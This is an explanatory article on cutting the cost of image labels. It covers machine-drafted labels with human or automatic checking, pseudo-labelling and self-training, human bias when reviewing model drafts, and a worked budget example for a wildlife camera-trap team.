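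4. A person corrects the pairs that fail, by adding, removing or editing masks. An earlier version of SAM turns the person's clicks into outlines.

At first people did all the checking, covering 4.3 million pairs. Their decisions then became training data for automatic verifiers. In each training example, the input was the image with the draft drawn on it and a short version of the instructions, and the output was the answer a person had chosen from five or six options. The correction step supplied more examples, because a mask drawn by a person is an example of a good mask, and a pair finished by a person is an example of a complete one. Carion and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a general model for text and images, on more than 200 million examples from both checks. They then trained a separate verifier for each check on about ten million high-quality human answers.

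The verifiers were compared with people on cases that several people had checked. One person's answer was set aside, and the majority vote of the others was treated as correct. On masks, the person agreed with the majority 75.0% of the time and the verifier 77.7%. On missing objects, the person agreed 81.8% of the time and the verifier 81.1%. The verifiers are about as good as one person, but one person disagrees with the majority in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

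With the verifiers in place, people could concentrate on corrections. Carion and colleagues retrained SAM 3 on the new labels 13 times, and fewer of its drafts needed correcting as the model improved.

### Where the time goes

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same pairs. The phrases were specialised food and drink terms, and neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on that subject.

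| Method | All pairs | Positive pairs | Negative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person labels from the phrase alone | 90 seconds | 236 seconds | 71 seconds |
| A person starts from draft masks | 86 seconds | 205 seconds | 70 seconds |
| People check the drafts in steps, then correct them | 50 seconds | 207 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Verifiers check the drafts, and people correct them | 23 seconds | 152 seconds | 6 seconds |

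Giving a person the drafts saved only four seconds. Most of the time saved came from splitting the work into quick checks and then giving those checks to a model. At crowd-worker wages, the labour cost of a pair falls from $0.38–0.75 to $0.10–0.19, excluding the cost of building and running the models.

The averages assume that 88.5% of pairs are negative, as in Meta's dataset. Negative pairs account for about 86% of the time saved. If half the pairs were negative, the average would fall from 154 seconds to 79, so the pipeline would be about twice as fast as a person rather than four times as fast.

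Meta needed so many negative pairs because SAM 3 has to learn when an object is absent. The most useful phrases name something similar to what the image shows, such as "tabby cat" for a photograph of a Siamese cat, and cause the current version of SAM 3 to draw a mask by mistake. In one experiment, adding 30 of these phrases per image raised the model's main score from 28.3 to 43.0. For the wildlife team, the nearest equivalent is an empty frame. If most of its archive is empty, a reliable automatic check for animals could save the team a lot of time, but outlining the animals would speed up much less.

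Drafts can also slow people down. Labelling a positive pair on video took 2,307 seconds from scratch and 3,221 seconds when people checked and corrected drafts. But people working from drafts found 9% more objects, because the drafts showed them things they would otherwise have missed.

### A test on a new domain

Carion and colleagues also tested whether the pipeline could label a new domain without people. They removed food and drink from the training data of both SAM 3 and the verifiers, then continued training SAM 3 on draft labels for that domain in one of three forms: raw (ordinary pseudo-labels), cleaned by the automatic verifiers, or checked and corrected by people.

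They first mixed each set in equal parts with high-quality data from other domains. The raw drafts improved the model somewhat, but much less than the other two sets did. The machine-verified labels did slightly worse than the human-corrected ones at first but nearly matched them as the amount of data grew. Eventually, the model trained on the machine-verified labels did better than the combination of SAM 3 and verifiers that had produced those labels.

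Without the general data, all three sets gave worse results, and the machine-verified labels fell further behind the human-corrected ones. Carion and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing objects, because a verifier can detect a missing mask but only a person adds it. A team that trains on machine-verified labels should therefore also train on its existing human labels.

The test is encouraging, but easier than moving to a new camera site. The food pictures came from a web collection that had also supplied much of the general training data, so the style of photograph was familiar even though the phrases were new. The verifiers were also trained on millions of human decisions, which a small team does not have. In other new domains, the mask verifier typically matched people immediately, but the verifier for missing objects needed thousands of new human answers to do so.

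### What human checking added

Carion and colleagues trained a lighter version of SAM 3 on different mixtures of data. They scored each trained model by multiplying a measure of how well its masks fit when the object is present by a measure of how reliably it detects whether the object is present.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing outside datasets | 23.7 |
| Outside datasets and machine-verified labels | 32.8 |
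| Outside datasets and human-checked labels | 45.5 |
| All three | 47.4 |
| People, for comparison | 70.8 |

The human-checked labels added 21.8 points, and the machine-verified labels added 9.1. When the mixture already included the human-checked labels, the machine-verified ones added only 1.9 points. The term "human-checked" is loose, because automatic verifiers accepted many of those labels and people handled the ones that failed.

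Each machine-verified label helped much less than a human-checked one. Training on a random 1% of the human-checked set, about 1.5 million pairs, gave a score of 34.0, compared with 32.8 for roughly 765 million machine-verified pairs. Part of the gap arose because the machine-verified set contained only web images with phrases from captions, while the test was broader. On the part of the test that matched those images and phrases, training on the machine-verified set gave 34.5, between the scores for 1% and 4% of the human-checked set. By that measure, the 765 million pairs were worth about 1.5 to 6 million human-checked ones. The lighter model also trained for less time than the full one, so it may not have made full use of such a large set.

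Even so, people would need roughly 9,000 to 37,000 hours to produce that many pairs at 23 seconds each. Machine-verified labels can be worth having even when each one adds little, provided the team already has a working pipeline.

After the verifiers took over, people still corrected the failures, checked all the video data and labelled the test images. Specialised subjects also needed new human labels. On a collection of 100 specialised detection datasets, SAM 3 scored 15.2 without further training and 36.5 after training on ten examples per class. It is weak on fine distinctions, such as aircraft types and medical terms, and on unusual images, such as thermal ones. Its training data include camera-trap photographs, so it would probably find the wildlife team's animals, but an ecologist might still have to name them.

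### When the model's labels are better

For some tasks, such as estimating the distance to everything in a single photograph, a model's labels can be more accurate than the ones that come with a dataset. People cannot judge the distance of every pixel by eye, so datasets of real photographs rely on depth sensors or on calculations from several views. These methods make errors on glass, mirrors, moving objects and thin structures such as chair legs.

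Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Anything V2*, replaced all their labelled photographs with 595,000 computer-generated images, which come with exact distances. This created a distribution shift, because generated scenes look cleaner than real ones and cover fewer kinds of place. Of the pre-trained networks they tried, only the largest DINOv2 worked well on real photographs, and even it made mistakes on skies and people's heads. They used it as a teacher to label 62 million real photographs and trained smaller students on the results. During training they ignored the tenth of each image where the student's output differed most from the teacher's label, since the label was probably wrong there.

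The table shows how often each student could tell which of two marked points was closer to the camera.

| Student | Generated images only | Generated and pseudo-labelled images | Pseudo-labelled photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Medium | 92.9% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Large | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

The teacher scored 97.4%. With the pseudo-labelled photographs, the smaller students did slightly better without the generated images and their exact labels, probably because they no longer learned anything useful about real scenes from those images. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on real photographs with their original labels, and again on the same photographs with the teacher's labels. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 89.7%.

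Unlabelled photographs helped most when they resembled the test images. Adding unlabelled indoor photographs raised the share of accurate pixels from 92.8% to 97.0% on an indoor test, and from 88.9% to 91.3% on street scenes.

On five established tests, the new model was about equal to its previous version. Yang and colleagues blame errors in those tests' labels, which is plausible because many of the labels come from the same kinds of sensor. But on the Transparent Surface Challenge, an existing test, the new model scored 83.6% and the previous version scored 53.5%. On a test that Yang and colleagues built, the new model scored 95.3% to 97.4%, depending on model size, compared with 88.5% for the previous version. *The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (2025) has since added the model as a baseline.

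The researchers also combined machine drafts with human checks to build their test. Four models judged which of two points was closer, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. Because all four models could be wrong together, the researchers looked for difficult pairs of points by hand as well. The wildlife team would have the same problem if it sent its ecologists only the photographs on which its classifiers disagreed, because they would never see a badger that every classifier calls a fox.

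### Labels that nobody checks

In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues removed the human check. They work at Voxel51, which sells software for managing image datasets. They gave general-purpose detectors the class names from four datasets, had them draw the boxes, and trained small detectors on the results. The scores below are average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by more than half. All the machine labels behind these scores come from one model, YOLO-World, with the same settings.

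| Dataset | Trained on human labels | Trained on machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| VOC (20 everyday classes) | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| COCO (80 everyday classes) | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| LVIS (1,203 classes, many of them rare) | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| BDD (10 classes, seen from a car) | 43.4 | 27.1 |

Labelling all four datasets by machine took 1.27 hours on one graphics processor and cost $1.18. Griffin and colleagues estimate that having people draw the boxes would have cost about $124,000, and this estimate is low because it assumes only one paid worker per box. At that price, machine labels are good value for everyday photographs. A larger detector trained on COCO's machine labels scored 53.8, compared with 49.6 for a smaller one trained on human labels, although the larger one reached 58.8 when trained on human labels.

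On driving images, the general-purpose detectors missed too many objects. YOLO-World found only about a quarter of those people had labelled. The small detector scored zero on "rider" and "motor" with the machine labels, compared with 31.3 and 32.0 with human ones. More descriptive class names might have helped, because "motor" is an unusual word for a motorcycle.

The best confidence threshold was also much lower than the 0.95 that FixMatch uses. On VOC, a threshold of 0.2 produced labels that were about 60% correct and covered 89% of the objects, and the detector trained on them scored 71.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the labels were 94% correct but covered only 56% of the objects, and the score fell to 61.2. During training, a detector treats everything without a box as background, so a missing label probably teaches it to ignore a real object. Drafting too many boxes is also safer when people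 will check them, because deleting a wrong box is easier than noticing a missing one.

Ranasinghe and Patel built a more elaborate pipeline in *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (November 2026). They used SAM to outline everything in an image, GPT-4o to list the objects in the scene, and CLIP to match the names to the outlines. They trained a detector on these labels, used its boxes to get better outlines from SAM, had a vision-language model check the names, and trained the detector again. It scored 60.8 on COCO, compared with 52.2 for the best earlier detector in their comparison. The earlier detectors had not trained on the target images, which probably explains part of the gain. On Roboflow-100, a set of specialised datasets, the new detector scored only 23.7.

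The pipeline needs no human labels for the target dataset, but people curated the data used to train its component models. Labelling is also slow, at about 45 seconds per image, even though the language model processes only one image from each group of similar ones. At that rate, one machine would take about 1,480 hours to label a set the size of COCO's 118,287 training images, compared with the 1,653 hours that Griffin and colleagues estimate people would need to draw COCO's boxes. Ranasinghe and Patel also report that when the language model misnames an unclear or partly hidden object, the error passes into the training labels.

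### Errors that look plausible

A human check catches only the errors that people notice and bother to fix. Penquitt and colleagues collected labels for the same objects with and without a suggested class. For kitchen items in COCO, the share of votes for the suggested class was 16.8 percentage points higher when people could see the suggestion. The effect was 7.0 points on VOC, 6.1 on Cityscapes and 4.5 for COCO's animals. They found no such bias on KITTI. People seem to follow the suggestion when objects are easy to confuse, which is also when a model is likely to be wrong. A statistical correction reduced the bias for kitchen items to 7.2 points, but it needs a sample of labels made without suggestions.

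Effort also affects how well people check labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from tables of emissions data. They corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right answer for each one they marked. SAM 3's pipeline partly avoids this problem because the person who rejects a mask does not have to redraw it. In the same 2025 study, people with a more negative attitude to AI were more accurate because they missed fewer of its mistakes, although they also changed more answers that were already right.

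People who heavily edit a model's draft labels may still not be thinking independently. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling ambiguous videos accepted only 24.2% of the AI-drafted segments unchanged and relabelled about half. They may have been adjusting the model's version of events instead of forming their own. Checking can also become a formality. One person interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said that "annotators over-trusted tool outputs".

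The same bias could pass into automatic verifiers. If people tend to accept plausible but wrong masks, a verifier trained on their decisions will learn to accept them too. Comparing the verifier with a majority vote would not reveal the problem, because the voters would have the same bias.

The wildlife team can measure how many errors its ecologists miss by mixing 100 deliberately wrong drafts into the ones they check. If they correct 70, about 30% of wrong drafts get past them, plus or minus nine percentage points. If 90% of the model's drafts are correct, 10,000 photographs would have 1,000 wrong drafts, and about 300 would survive the check. Those errors would make up only 3% of the labels, but they would be concentrated in the pairs of species that both the model and the ecologists find hard to separate, and a classifier trained on these labels would learn the same confusions. The deliberate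 errors should therefore be believable, such as "fox" for a blurred badger.

Models can also help find mistakes in human labels. Penquitt and colleagues ran a detector over existing datasets and listed the detections that matched no human label, starting with the most confident. This simple method beat three specialised ones. At its best setting on COCO, it found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of the objects it flagged were real errors. A person would therefore find about two mistakes for every five flagged objects they checked, which may be a good use of time on a test set.

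The test set needs labels from people who have not seen a model's draft. Otherwise, draft errors that reviewers miss will count as correct answers, and the model that made the drafts will look better than it is. For their main image test, Carion and colleagues had three people label each positive pair without seeing SAM 3's output.

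## Dividing a budget between the two

Machine drafts can make labels cheaper, but a team still has to decide how many to buy and whether to pay for self-training too. It can't decide this from published results, because the share of the gap that unlabelled data closed ranged from nothing on camera traps to 83% in driving. The team has to measure the gains from more labels and from self-training on its own data, which may take a few thousand labels.

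### The procedure

1. Label a random test set from the target, spread over many cameras. Use half of it for the decisions below and keep the other half for the final result.
2. Label a pilot set from other cameras in the target, and tune a pre-trained model on it. This is the supervised baseline.
3. Train the same model on half of the pilot set, or on several fractions of it, and fit a learning curve to the errors.
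4. Check a sample of pseudo-labels. If they look sound, run self-training once on unlabelled target data, starting from the same model and the same labels.
5. Use the curve to find how many labels alone would have given the same error. Subtracting the labels the team already has gives the label equivalent.
6. Buy whichever improvement costs less, in instalments, and update the curve after each one.

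The team starts with the first three steps because it needs them whichever route it takes. Self-training comes later because most of its cost is engineering time, which the team cannot recover if the method fails.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The wildlife team tunes a pre-trained model on photographs from its new sites. The error is 30% with 2,000 labels and 26% with 4,000, so the steepness of the learning curve is

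*b* = ln(30/26) / ln 2 ≈ 0.206

Self-training on unsorted photographs from the same sites costs $5,000 and brings the error down to 23%. Labels alone would reach 23% with

4,000 × (26/23)^(1/*b*) ≈ 7,240 labels

The label equivalent is therefore about 3,240, so self-training is the better buy if a label costs more than $5,000 / 3,240, or about $1.54. At $2 a label, the same improvement would cost $6,480 in labels, so self-training is cheaper. At $0.30 a label, it would cost about $970, so buying labels is much cheaper.

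*How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (Newell and Deng, 2020) expresses the label equivalent as a ratio, *U*(*n*) = *n̂*/*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of labels the team has and *n̂* is the number it would need to reach the same accuracy with labels alone. Here *U* is 0.81, so self-training is worth about four extra labels for every five the team already has.

The team can rule out some trials before paying for them. At $0.30 a label, $5,000 buys about 16,700 labels, which on this curve would cut the error to 18.5%. Self-training, starting from 26%, is unlikely to beat that, so the team should skip the trial. At $2 a label, the same $5,000 would cut the error only to 23.5%, so a trial is reasonable.

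Reaching a more ambitious target of 20% error with labels alone would take about 14,000 labels in all, 10,000 more than the team has. If self-training always cuts the error by the same proportion, the team could use it to reach that target with about 7,900 labels in all.

| Route to 20% error | Cost at $2 a label | Cost at $0.30 a label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | $20,500 | $3,100 |
| Self-training and 3,900 more labels | $12,700 | $6,200 |

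The same $5,000 now saves about 6,400 labels, so the break-even price falls to $0.78.

### A poor curve fit

The calculation raises a ratio of errors to the power 1/*b*, which is nearly 5 here, so small inaccuracies in the error figures produce large inaccuracies in the number of labels. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Label equivalent | Break-even price |
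|---|---|---|
| None | 3,240 | $1.54 |
| 4,000 labels give 25% error | 1,490 | $3.35 |
| 4,000 labels give 27% error | 7,490 | $0.67 |
| Self-training gives 24% error | 1,890 | $2.64 |
| Self-training gives 22% error | 4,980 | $1.00 |
| Labels can never cut the error below 15% | 4,150 | $1.20 |

A measurement from a test set of 1,000 photographs can easily be off by one point. The decision at $0.30 is the same in every row, but the decision at $2 changes in two of them. A team whose label price is close to the break-even price should improve its measurements before it spends much on labels or semi-supervised learning.

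The last row matters more when the target is far from the current error. If 15 points of error would remain no matter how many labels the team bought, reaching 20% error would take about 23,000 labels instead of 14,000. The team cannot tell these cases apart from only two points on the curve.

Real curves do flatten in this way. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, trained a small classifier on top of a frozen ImageNet network to sort photographs of clouds. The error was 36.5% with 100 labels, 27.0% with about 4,000 and 26.5% with 10,000. A power law through the first two results predicts about 25% with 10,000 labels, so the last 6,000 labels reduced the error by half a point instead of the expected two. Pseudo-labels and active learning gave no large or consistent gain either. The frozen network may have been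 the limit, in which case a better model would have been a better use of the budget than more data, labelled or unlabelled.

*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the group's work on forecasting, measured how often a power-law plan misses its target. In simulations on six datasets, the plan missed in 36% to 100% of cases with one round of buying and in 6% to 86% with five. The paper's own method fits the curve many times to resampled points to get a range of likely requirements instead of a single number, then weighs the cost of more data against a penalty for missing the target. It missed in 4% to 60% of cases with one round and in 0% to 29% with five, usually at a higher cost.

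### A target for the worst group

If the team cares most about the species its model identifies least accurately, it should do the whole calculation for that species. If self-training cuts the overall error but raises the error on polecats, its label equivalent for polecats is negative, and self-training is not worth paying for, whatever labels cost.

Polecat labels are expensive, though. If 2% of photographs show polecats, finding one by labelling photographs at random costs an average of $15 at $0.30 a label, or $100 at $2. The team should therefore use its classifier to search for them, as it does for the test set.

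The cloud study shows why accurate pseudo-labels may not help a weak group. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of the pseudo-labels that Bou Dagher and colleagues accepted were correct, but they came disproportionately from the easy types of sky. Active learning picked more photographs of the hard types, including mixed clouds, which made up only 348 of the 10,000 training images, but the extra labels improved the results only modestly.

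### Machine-drafted labels

Having people check labels drafted by a model lowers the price of a label, which favours buying labels. If checking a draft costs $0.50 and labelling from scratch costs $2, the 3,240 labels in the example cost $1,620 and beat self-training. The saving must cover the cost of setting up drafting, and it shrinks if people approve the model's mistakes. The team should therefore fit its learning curve to checked drafts if it plans to buy them.

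Griffin and colleagues found that labels from a general-purpose model cost almost nothing if no human checks them. The choice then depends only on accuracy. Training on these labels is a form of self-training, with the general-purpose model as the teacher.

The model that drafts labels for the ecologists to check can also label the rest of the archive for self-training, so money spent on drafting covers part of the cost of self-training.

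### A shift that recurs every season

Suppose the team moves its cameras to new valleys every season, and $4,000 of the $5,000 is one-time engineering. Four seasons of self-training then cost $8,000. If matching the gain took 3,240 new labels each season, the team would need 12,960 labels, so the break-even price falls to $0.62 a label. More seasons lower it further, but never below about $0.31, because each season still costs $1,000 for computing and checks. At $0.30 a label, the team should keep buying labels.

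The calculation is different for cameras that stay in place through winter and summer. Last winter's labels should still be useful next winter, so the team may need to buy most of them only once. In either case, the team needs a small new test set each season, because a teacher model that worked in one valley can fail in the next.

### Why the two purchases can add up

Labels and unlabelled data can correct different mistakes. If the teacher classifies a group of badgers at a new site as foxes, a few labels from that site can correct it, which improves every pseudo-label in the group. Pseudo-labels cover the many easy photographs, so the ecologists can spend their time on hard ones. In speech experiments by Hsu and colleagues, unlabelled telephone audio and telephone transcripts together gave a much lower error than either did alone.

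In *Combining MixMatch and Active Learning for Better Accuracy with Fewer Labels*, Song, Berthelot and Rostamizadeh (2019) tested this division of labour on CIFAR-10. They trained a model with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, and added labels for the images it classified with the least confidence. The model reached 94.1% accuracy with 2,000 labels chosen this way, compared with 93.7% with 4,000 random ones. With 4,000 chosen labels it reached 95.2%, slightly more than with 16,000 random ones. There was no distribution shift, so the model's uncertainty was probably a better guide to which images to label than it would be at a new site.

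The closest test under shift uses text. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) adapted BERT, a small language model, from one dataset of hateful posts to another in six combinations, and scored each version by ROC-AUC.

| Training on the target dataset | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
| BERT's own pseudo-labels | 0.647 |
| Pseudo-labels from a larger model, LLaMA-3 | 0.861 |
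| Pseudo-labels and 2,000 human labels, best version for each pair | 0.914 |

The last figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test data to pick the best version. But pseudo-labels and human labels together also beat human labels alone at the same labelling budget when the researchers chose the posts at random. A combined method needed 200 to 800 human labels to overtake the best method that used none. In most of the combinations, human labels alone had not overtaken that method even with 2,000. Including LLaMA's pseudo-labels in training mattered more than how the researchers chose the posts to label.

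Their method is easy to copy. After each purchase, they started again from the model trained on the source and retrained it on all the pseudo-labels and human labels, using the human label wherever both existed. The quality of the teacher can also determine whether self-training helps, since BERT's own pseudo-labels lowered the score and LLaMA-3's raised it. A team that gets a poor result from its own classifier's pseudo-labels should try a stronger teacher before giving up on the unlabelled data.

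Self-training may help less as labels accumulate. Newell and Deng compared networks pre-trained on unlabelled computer-generated images with networks trained from scratch. The pre-trained networks needed fewer labels at first, but this advantage usually disappeared before the networks trained from scratch had stopped improving. Their study covers self-supervised pre-training, but self-training could follow the same pattern. If *U* in the worked example fell from 0.81 to 0.4 as labels accumulated, reaching 20% would take about 10,200 labels with self-training instead of 7,900, and the break-even price would rise from $0.78 to $1.23. The team can check for this by repeating self-training with only half of its pilot labels, which takes computing time but no new labels.

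If ecologists tend to skip photographs that are hard to classify, the skipped ones can be informative because they show where two species look alike. Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026) prove in *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* that, with a model of this skipping, the data can provide more information than if the same number of labels had been placed at random. The result depends on having a good model of why people skip, but recording "skipped as unclear" separately from "not yet seen" takes almost no effort.

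### The budget as a formula

Let *n*_L and *n*_U be the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, *c*_L and *c*_U their prices, *C* the fixed cost of self-training and *B* the budget. The team wants to

minimise error(*n*_L, *n*_U) subject to *c*_L *n*_L + *c*_U *n*_U + *C* = *B*

At the best split that uses both, the last dollar spent on each gives the same gain:

(fall in error from one more label) / *c*_L = (fall in error from one more unlabelled example) / *c*_U

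If the two sides were unequal, the team could lower the error by moving a dollar from one kind of data to the other. This condition omits the fixed cost *C*, so the team must also compare the resulting plan with one that avoids *C* by spending everything on labels. An existing archive makes *c*_U very small, so the team may run out of useful photographs before the two sides are equal.

Self-training has a fixed cost, so a small budget is better spent on labels alone. In the worked example, at $0.30 a label, this holds up to a budget of about $10,000 beyond the pilot. Above that, self-training plus labels is better if *U* stays at 0.81. But the team measured *U* on only 4,000 labels, and $10,000 buys over 33,000, so the crossover is very uncertain.

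Some problems have an exact answer. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) covers the estimation of an average outcome from a few labels and many model predictions. The best split there is

*n*_L / *n*_U = (σ_error / σ_prediction) × √(*c*_U / *c*_L)

where σ_error is the standard deviation of the model's errors and σ_prediction that of its predictions. If the two are equal and a label costs 100 times as much as an unlabelled example, the team should buy ten unlabelled examples per label. The ratio is only ten because each extra unlabelled example helps less than the one before. The best ratio is also the same for every budget, as it is for a different learning problem in *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets* (2019). Neither result includes a fixed cost, so neither applies directly to a team that has to build a self-training pipeline.

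Both σ values have to come from a small first sample. *Asymptotic Analysis of Generative Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010) describes a similar two-stage procedure, in which a team labels a small sample, uses it to estimate how accuracy depends on the number of labels, and then decides how many more to buy.

Song and colleagues measured how many unlabelled images one more label could replace without changing an image classifier's accuracy. A team should buy the label if that number exceeds *c*_L/*c*_U, the price of a label divided by the price of an unlabelled image. On CIFAR-10, the number was about 20 with 500 labels and under 3 with more than 2,000. On house numbers, it sometimes fell below zero, which would mean that extra labels were worthless, but the researchers suspect that their method needed retuning for those cases. Suppose a label costs $0.05 and storing an unlabelled photograph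 for a year costs a third of a cent. The price ratio is then 15, so the team should buy labels at first and collect more photographs later. The rule ignores engineering time and assumes that all the images come from the same source.

Mahmood and colleagues also planned purchases of labelled and unlabelled driving images together, with each unlabelled image costing 0.5% to 10% as much as a labelled one. Over five rounds, their method missed the target in 2% to 9% of cases, compared with 16% to 21% for a power-law plan. With a single round, their method's spending sometimes averaged more than 14 times the minimum, even after they dropped the most extreme cases. Forecasting two kinds of data is harder than forecasting one, so a team that buys both has an even stronger reason to buy in instalments.

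The method needs a dollar value for failure. In the paper's example, a start-up pays $1 an image and loses $1 million in profit if its detector falls short of a performance target. If the start-up can buy images only once, it should keep adding to the order until one more image would cut the chance of failure by less than one in a million.

Choosing between two kinds of label is a similar problem. In *Full or Weak annotations?*, Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023) divided a budget between full outlines and image tags, which cost about a hundredth as much. They bought labels in instalments. After each one, they trained models on many random subsets of the labels they had, to estimate how each kind affected the score and decide what to buy next. Their plans came close to the best fixed split, which nobody could have known in advance. The wildlife team could do the same with labels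 and unlabelled photographs by leaving out some of each during training.

### When more unlabelled data do not help

The formula gives a clear answer only if each extra unlabelled example helps less than the one before. Zhou (2025), in *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment*, found a less regular pattern. The task was to predict the strength of a fibre composite from an image of its microstructure. Each label came from a computer simulation that took about 45 minutes, while the images were easy to generate.

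| Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Test error (mean squared, × 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | None | 27.4 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 250 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 250 | 3,000 | 2.1 |
| 250 | 4,000 | 4.4 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 4.9 |
| 900 | None | 2.1 |

With 3,000 unlabelled images, 250 labels did as well as 900. The label equivalent was therefore 650 labels, or about 490 hours of simulation, far more than the 33 hours that training took on an ordinary workstation. But with 4,000 or 5,000 unlabelled images the error more than doubled, and Zhou concludes that more unlabelled data "does not ensure performance gains". Zhou suggests that images outside the range of the labelled ones confused the model.

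Chance may also explain part of the pattern. The test set had only 50 images, and the same images were used to pick 3,000 as the best number, so 650 is probably an overestimate. Even the worst result with unlabelled images was far better than 250 labels alone, so the evidence for using some unlabelled data is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number. To guard against the problem, a team can run self-training on half of its pool and on all of it, then compare the two on labelled photographs that it does not use for the final test.
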